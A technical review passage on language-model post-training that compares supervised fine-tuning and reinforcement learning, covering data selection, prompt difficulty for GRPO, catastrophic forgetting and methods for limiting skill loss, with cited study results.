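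The SFT score still has some predictive value. Pass@1 had a rank correlation of about 0.7 or more with the final result throughout Kang and colleagues' table. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), the best of three SFT mixtures for Llama 3.1 8B remained the best after DPO, although it led by only 0.12 points. *Tulu 3* ran RL on GSM8K from an SFT model and from a better model that had also been through DPO. Both reached the same training reward, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and the stronger starting model usually did better on the test set.

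A developer could therefore use the SFT score and held-out loss to discard checkpoints that are poor on both, then rank the rest by pass@64. A short RL trial is a riskier test, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. RL settings tuned on one checkpoint can also fail to help another. Motif Technologies reports in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) that settings that raised a pretrained checkpoint's AIME score by about 18% brought no gain, or a loss, when the company applied them to its reasoning SFT model.

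### Teacher responses that fit the model

When another model writes the SFT responses, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected responses to the same prompts from several models and removed those with wrong answers. Their method, GRAPE, keeps the responses that are most probable under the model about to be trained. On coding and mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7% after SFT on these responses, compared with 42.9% after SFT on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher. The other three models gained less, 2.7 to 5.1 points. Training on three times as many randomly chosen responses also did worse than GRAPE.

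SFT data can fit the model too closely. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model, generated solutions with it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4% when trained this way, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original dataset. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety.

Motif Technologies saw an even larger difference between teachers. Its model scored 51.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench before the company added synthetic reasoning traces to the SFT data. Traces from seed-oss-36b raised the score to 63.7%, while traces from the much larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%. The company suspects that the structure and level of detail of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning didn't suit a 12.7-billion-parameter student. It didn't isolate this effect from other differences between the traces, such as length, and the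 comparison covers only one student and one benchmark.

Both results are for models after SFT, so they don't show which data prepares a model best for RL. There is some reason to doubt that the same data is best for both. A response's total probability is the product of its token probabilities, so short responses tend to be more probable. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a 50-token response would be about 70,000 times as probable as a 100-token one. Kang and colleagues observed that short solutions were closer to what their models already wrote, and training on these solutions helped SFT but limited what RL could improve.

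The study of SFT loss functions did test fit after RL. Its method, PEAR, keeps all the data but gives each token a weight based on what follows it:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, $y_{<j}$ is the text before token $j$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If the teacher gave the rest of the response a probability of 0.72 and the student gives it 0.036, the weight is 0.05 before any discount. The student then learns little from a token that leads to text it would seldom write in RL. The researchers cap the weights because products over long responses can become extremely large or small.

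After identical RL, PEAR raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 on logic puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3%. This was the largest gain in pass@1, but PEAR also beat ordinary SFT on other models and on mathematics. Fit therefore seems to help RL, at least when the developer keeps the full range of examples and changes only their weights.

### Which prompts to use after SFT

Developers often reuse SFT prompts in later stages because good prompts are scarce. The Tulu 3 project tested the effect of this reuse on DPO by comparing preference data built from 100,000 prompts used in SFT with data built from unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, and the best mixture contained both.

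Prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, were an exception. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a mixture with reused WildChat prompts averaged 62.3 points, and adding unused ones lowered this to 61.6. The project therefore left the unused prompts out for that model but included them for the 70-billion-parameter one. Such small differences don't justify a strict rule for or against reuse. Increasing the number of different prompts had a clearer benefit, whereas making 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 from the same 64,000 prompts hardly changed the results.

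The range of prompts matters in RL too. To isolate its effect, Clay and colleagues rewarded responses at random, so the rewards contained no information about quality. With 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on mathematics tests. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one test and got worse on another. Their explanation is that repeated training on a few prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, which for this model was often correct. Training OLMo 3 on the narrow set instead lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. The narrow and broad sets differed in size as well as subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a lack of variety.

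Difficulty matters because GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses. If a program marks answers as right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is 99% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 57% at a success rate of 10%, and 8% at 1%. It is also 8% at a success rate of 99%, so very easy problems waste as much computing time as very hard ones. Generating 64 responses raises the chance for a problem with a 1% success rate to 47%, but takes eight times as much computing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, warns that training on a problem the model never solves looks exactly like a slow start, and recommends beginning with easy problems and making them harder.

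Motif Technologies filtered its prompts just before RL by generating five responses to each. It kept mathematics problems with one to four correct answers, and instruction-following prompts with one or two. This removes problems the policy can't solve, but also many it could have learned from. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts. The right range of difficulty also changes during training, so a developer who retests the unsolved problems later may find that some have become useful.

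A mixture of right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee a useful signal. In the arithmetic experiment, the forward-only model guessed correctly on about a tenth of the problems it couldn't solve. Many of its groups would have passed a filter for mixed answers, but rewarding lucky guesses taught it nothing. Learned reward models usually give different scores even to equally bad responses, so a developer can't find prompts that are too hard for the model by looking for tied rewards and has to read some of the responses.

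## Which skills are lost between SFT and RL, and what limits the loss?

A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training it on one can worsen its performance on others. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and neither the SFT loss nor the reward measures it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, SFT usually caused far more forgetting than RL with checkable rewards. But InstructGPT's performance on other tasks dropped considerably during RL with a learned reward model, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by continuing to train on the original pretraining text.

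### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI's first RL runs lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
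| QuAC (a conversation about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On reading and translation, the RL model did much worse than the SFT model. The comparison isn't exact, because RL started from a different SFT model, one trained for fewer epochs and with some pretraining text mixed in. The reading scores also measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to give fuller answers can lose points without understanding less. Some skills improved, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 71% after RL.

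The remedy was to add a second term to the RL objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This rewards the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text well. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RL response, which doubled the training time. Annotators liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without pretraining text. Benchmark scores recovered less fully when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, for instance, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 after RL, and adding pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

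Adding pretraining text during RL also reverses some of the improvements RL had made. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model answered truthfully 55% of the time after ordinary RL but 30% when pretraining text was added, slightly below GPT-3. For the largest model, the rate fell slightly, from 76% to 71%.

OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model. Even at 100 times the usual coefficient, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with the SFT model only on responses to the RL prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the policy changes on translation or reading tests. Pretraining text, however, contains material similar to both.

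### SFT and RL on the same task

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The SFT responses came from a larger Llama model, and the RL method was GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

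| Training task | Gain from SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain from RL | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B lost between 5.6 and 29.2 points with SFT and at most 0.2 with RL.

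A model may still have a skill that it seems to have lost in this way. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may simply have begun to treat every prompt as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

SFT forgets less at a lower learning rate, so a comparison at one setting could be unfair to it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve between learning a new skill and keeping older ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model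 to pick up a can, and tested it on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, the older skills hardly changed with RL but declined with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, studied a narrower loss, on variants of the training task. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then either more SFT or RL. In a navigation task described in text, the model trained on compass directions such as "north" and was tested on relative ones such as "left". Its accuracy per step on relative directions was 80.8% after the initial SFT, 91.8% after RL and 1.3% after more SFT. In a card game where the model had to make 24 from four cards, training counted jacks, queens and kings as 10. When the test counted them as 11, 12 and 13, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with more SFT.

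Part of RL's gain in the card game came from letting the model retry after a verifier gave feedback on each attempt. Accuracy on the changed rules rose by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 with one. Better SFT data may also narrow the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data of vision-language models to do this. It also notes that smaller models sometimes reason better after SFT on a stronger model's responses than after RL.

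### Why on-policy training changes less

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, show how to write SFT as a kind of RL. For a reference response $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

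In SFT, the implied reward is zero for every response except the reference, where it is one divided by the probability the model gives that reference. If that probability is 0.001, the implied reward is 1,000. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards text it would seldom write, while RL mostly reinforces responses it already produces.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. The always-correct policy closest to the starting model keeps the two correct answers in proportion, at 0.86 and 0.14, and has a KL divergence of 0.36 from that model. If the SFT data contains only the less likely correct answer, a policy that imitates the data perfectly has a divergence of 2.30, although it is no more accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training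 with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest always-correct policy, even without a KL penalty.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that labelled images of digits as even or odd and had also learned to classify clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different outputs could be correct. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models, it explained 71%. When the researchers chose the SFT labels so that the target was the correct one closest to the starting network, the network forgot less with SFT than with RL. In this experiment, a nearby target therefore protected older skills, and RL tends to find such a target by itself.

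Learning from wrong answers does not seem to explain why RL forgets less than SFT. On the chemistry questions, an RL method that learned only from correct responses retained about as much as GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong responses forgot about as much as SFT.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that SFT minimises the KL divergence over samples from the target, while RL minimises it over the policy's own samples. SFT should therefore spread probability over everything in the target, and RL should concentrate it, which once seemed to imply that SFT would forget less than RL. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves and found that the result depended on how many curves the policy had. With a single curve, SFT did forget slightly less. With one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, RL moved the second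 and left the first almost unchanged, whereas SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new target.

### Results that don't fit

In other experiments, closeness to the starting model predicts forgetting less reliably. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge, SFT on the model's own responses gave a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points, while SFT on the larger model's responses gave a higher divergence (48) but a smaller loss (28.9 points). The correlation is low partly because it pools all the tasks, and the divergences on the arithmetic puzzles, which ran into the hundreds, aren't comparable with those on the other tasks.

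SFT on the model's own correct responses is harder for the theory to explain. In principle, sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers gives the always-correct policy closest to that model. Yet after this kind of SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 19.5 points on other tasks, compared with 0.9 after RL. Its KL divergence was about 25 times that of the RL model, so training had moved it far from the distribution its data came from. One possible reason is that the model trained repeatedly on at most five responses per prompt and learned those particular texts.

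RL can also cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, it began to damage old knowledge when the new target was far from anything the policy already did. The main practical example is InstructGPT, which lost skills during RL. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO stops changing the policy on a prompt once every sampled answer is correct, whereas a learned reward model still gives those answers different scores, which can keep changing their style after their quality has stopped improving. This may explain the difference between InstructGPT and the recent comparisons, but those comparisons all used checkable rewards, so they can't test it.

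### Bringing SFT data closer to the model

The most direct way to limit the loss is to refresh the training data. Chen and colleagues sampled new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on instruction-following and general knowledge, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch takes less compute than sampling at every step, but it still requires a way to check the answers.

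Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, avoid checking the model's own responses. Their method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, has three steps:

1. Run ordinary SFT and save ten checkpoints along the way.
2. Have each checkpoint answer every training prompt.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, using the reference answer a quarter of the time and a randomly chosen checkpoint's answer otherwise.

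The early checkpoints write much like the original model and the later ones more like the reference data. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the results were:

| Training | MATH | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Multi-step reading (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| SFT on a larger model's responses | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| SFT on the starting model's responses | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
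| SFT on the last checkpoint's responses | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

TMS preserved nearly as much skill as GRPO, and the mixture of responses from different checkpoints worked much better than responses from any single checkpoint. TMS requires a second SFT run and ten generated responses per prompt. The larger model's responses had also passed a correctness filter, so the experiment used some checking.

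TMS may also prepare a model better for RL. On MATH, Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 74% of problems at least once in 100 attempts after TMS and 66% after ordinary SFT, although the two methods' single-attempt scores were almost equal. Khan and colleagues didn't run RL from these models.

Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They attribute much of the forgetting to a growing mismatch between the model and its fixed labels, which they detect as a rise in held-out loss. But in their own SFT run, the score on science questions fell from 66.9% to 52.3% while held-out loss was still improving, and only from 52.3% to 45.2% after it began to rise. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have prevented only about a third of the drop, so developers need to test unrelated skills directly during SFT.

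Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, keep the expert's solution but reword it. They use RL to train a small add-on to the model that rewrites reference answers. A rewrite gets no reward unless its final answer is correct and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts its reasoning. The reward is then higher if the original model would be likely to write the rewrite from the question alone, and if the rewrite differs from others of the same answer. The researchers trained the rewriter on 50,000 mathematics examples, then used it to rewrite another 50,000 for SFT, keeping the original answer whenever a rewrite failed the check.

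| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, maths | Llama 3.2 3B, general | Mistral 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT on the original answers | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SFT on rewrites from a fixed instruction (SDFT) | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| The same, only where the model fails (Mind the Gap) | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| SFT on rewrites from the trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |
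| GRPO | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |

The trained rewriter cut the general loss from 8.0 to 2.0 points for Llama and from 7.8 to 3.0 for Mistral, while keeping most or all of the gain in mathematics. Mistral lost 4.2 points under GRPO itself, so RL with a checkable reward can also do harm. The rewriter's advantage over GRPO probably comes from the expert solutions, which show the model how to solve problems it would fail on its own. However, the method needs an RL run and a strong judge before SFT can begin, so it isn't a low-resource substitute for RL.

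### What each safeguard protects

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying earlier data | Skills that the replayed text exercises, along with its bad habits | Access to the data and extra training time |
| Adding an SFT loss to RL | Skills that the added examples cover | Good examples, and a balance to tune between the two losses |
| KL penalty | Behaviour on the RL prompts | Lower reward and memory for a reference model |
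| Near-on-policy SFT data | A broad range of skills in tests so far | Generating responses and usually checking them |
| Averaging model weights | Part of whatever the earlier model could do | Part of the new skill |

Replay lets a developer choose what to protect. Its main limitation is that few companies that fine-tune someone else's model have the original training data. Wang and colleagues designed their method for cases where that data is unavailable.

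Mixed SFT and RL objectives are usually meant to help a policy learn the new task rather than preserve older skills. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that trains on the beginning of a reference answer with the SFT loss, then lets the policy finish the answer and trains on that part with RL. Another switches to SFT when the policy is doing badly and back to RL when it improves. These methods protect older skills only if the added examples exercise them, and examples from a very different model could add to the forgetting.

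The KL penalty did little to reduce forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Models trained with GRPO forgot roughly as much without the penalty as with a coefficient of 0.05, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following. A small KL divergence can indicate that a model has kept its skills, even if penalizing the divergence is not a good way to preserve them.

Weight averaging combines two versions of the same model after training:

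$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Averaging the SFT and RL weights needs no new data or training, and a developer can try several values of the mixing proportion $\lambda$ and keep the best compromise. It works only if the two sets of weights are close enough that the averaged model still produces sensible outputs. InstructGPT used a different kind of averaging, which counted the most recent RL updates most heavily. That smooths out noise in training but does little to preserve the SFT model.

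The main comparisons for TMS and the trained rewriter include neither replay nor weight averaging, so it is unclear whether the newer methods are worth the extra work for a developer who still has the earlier training data.
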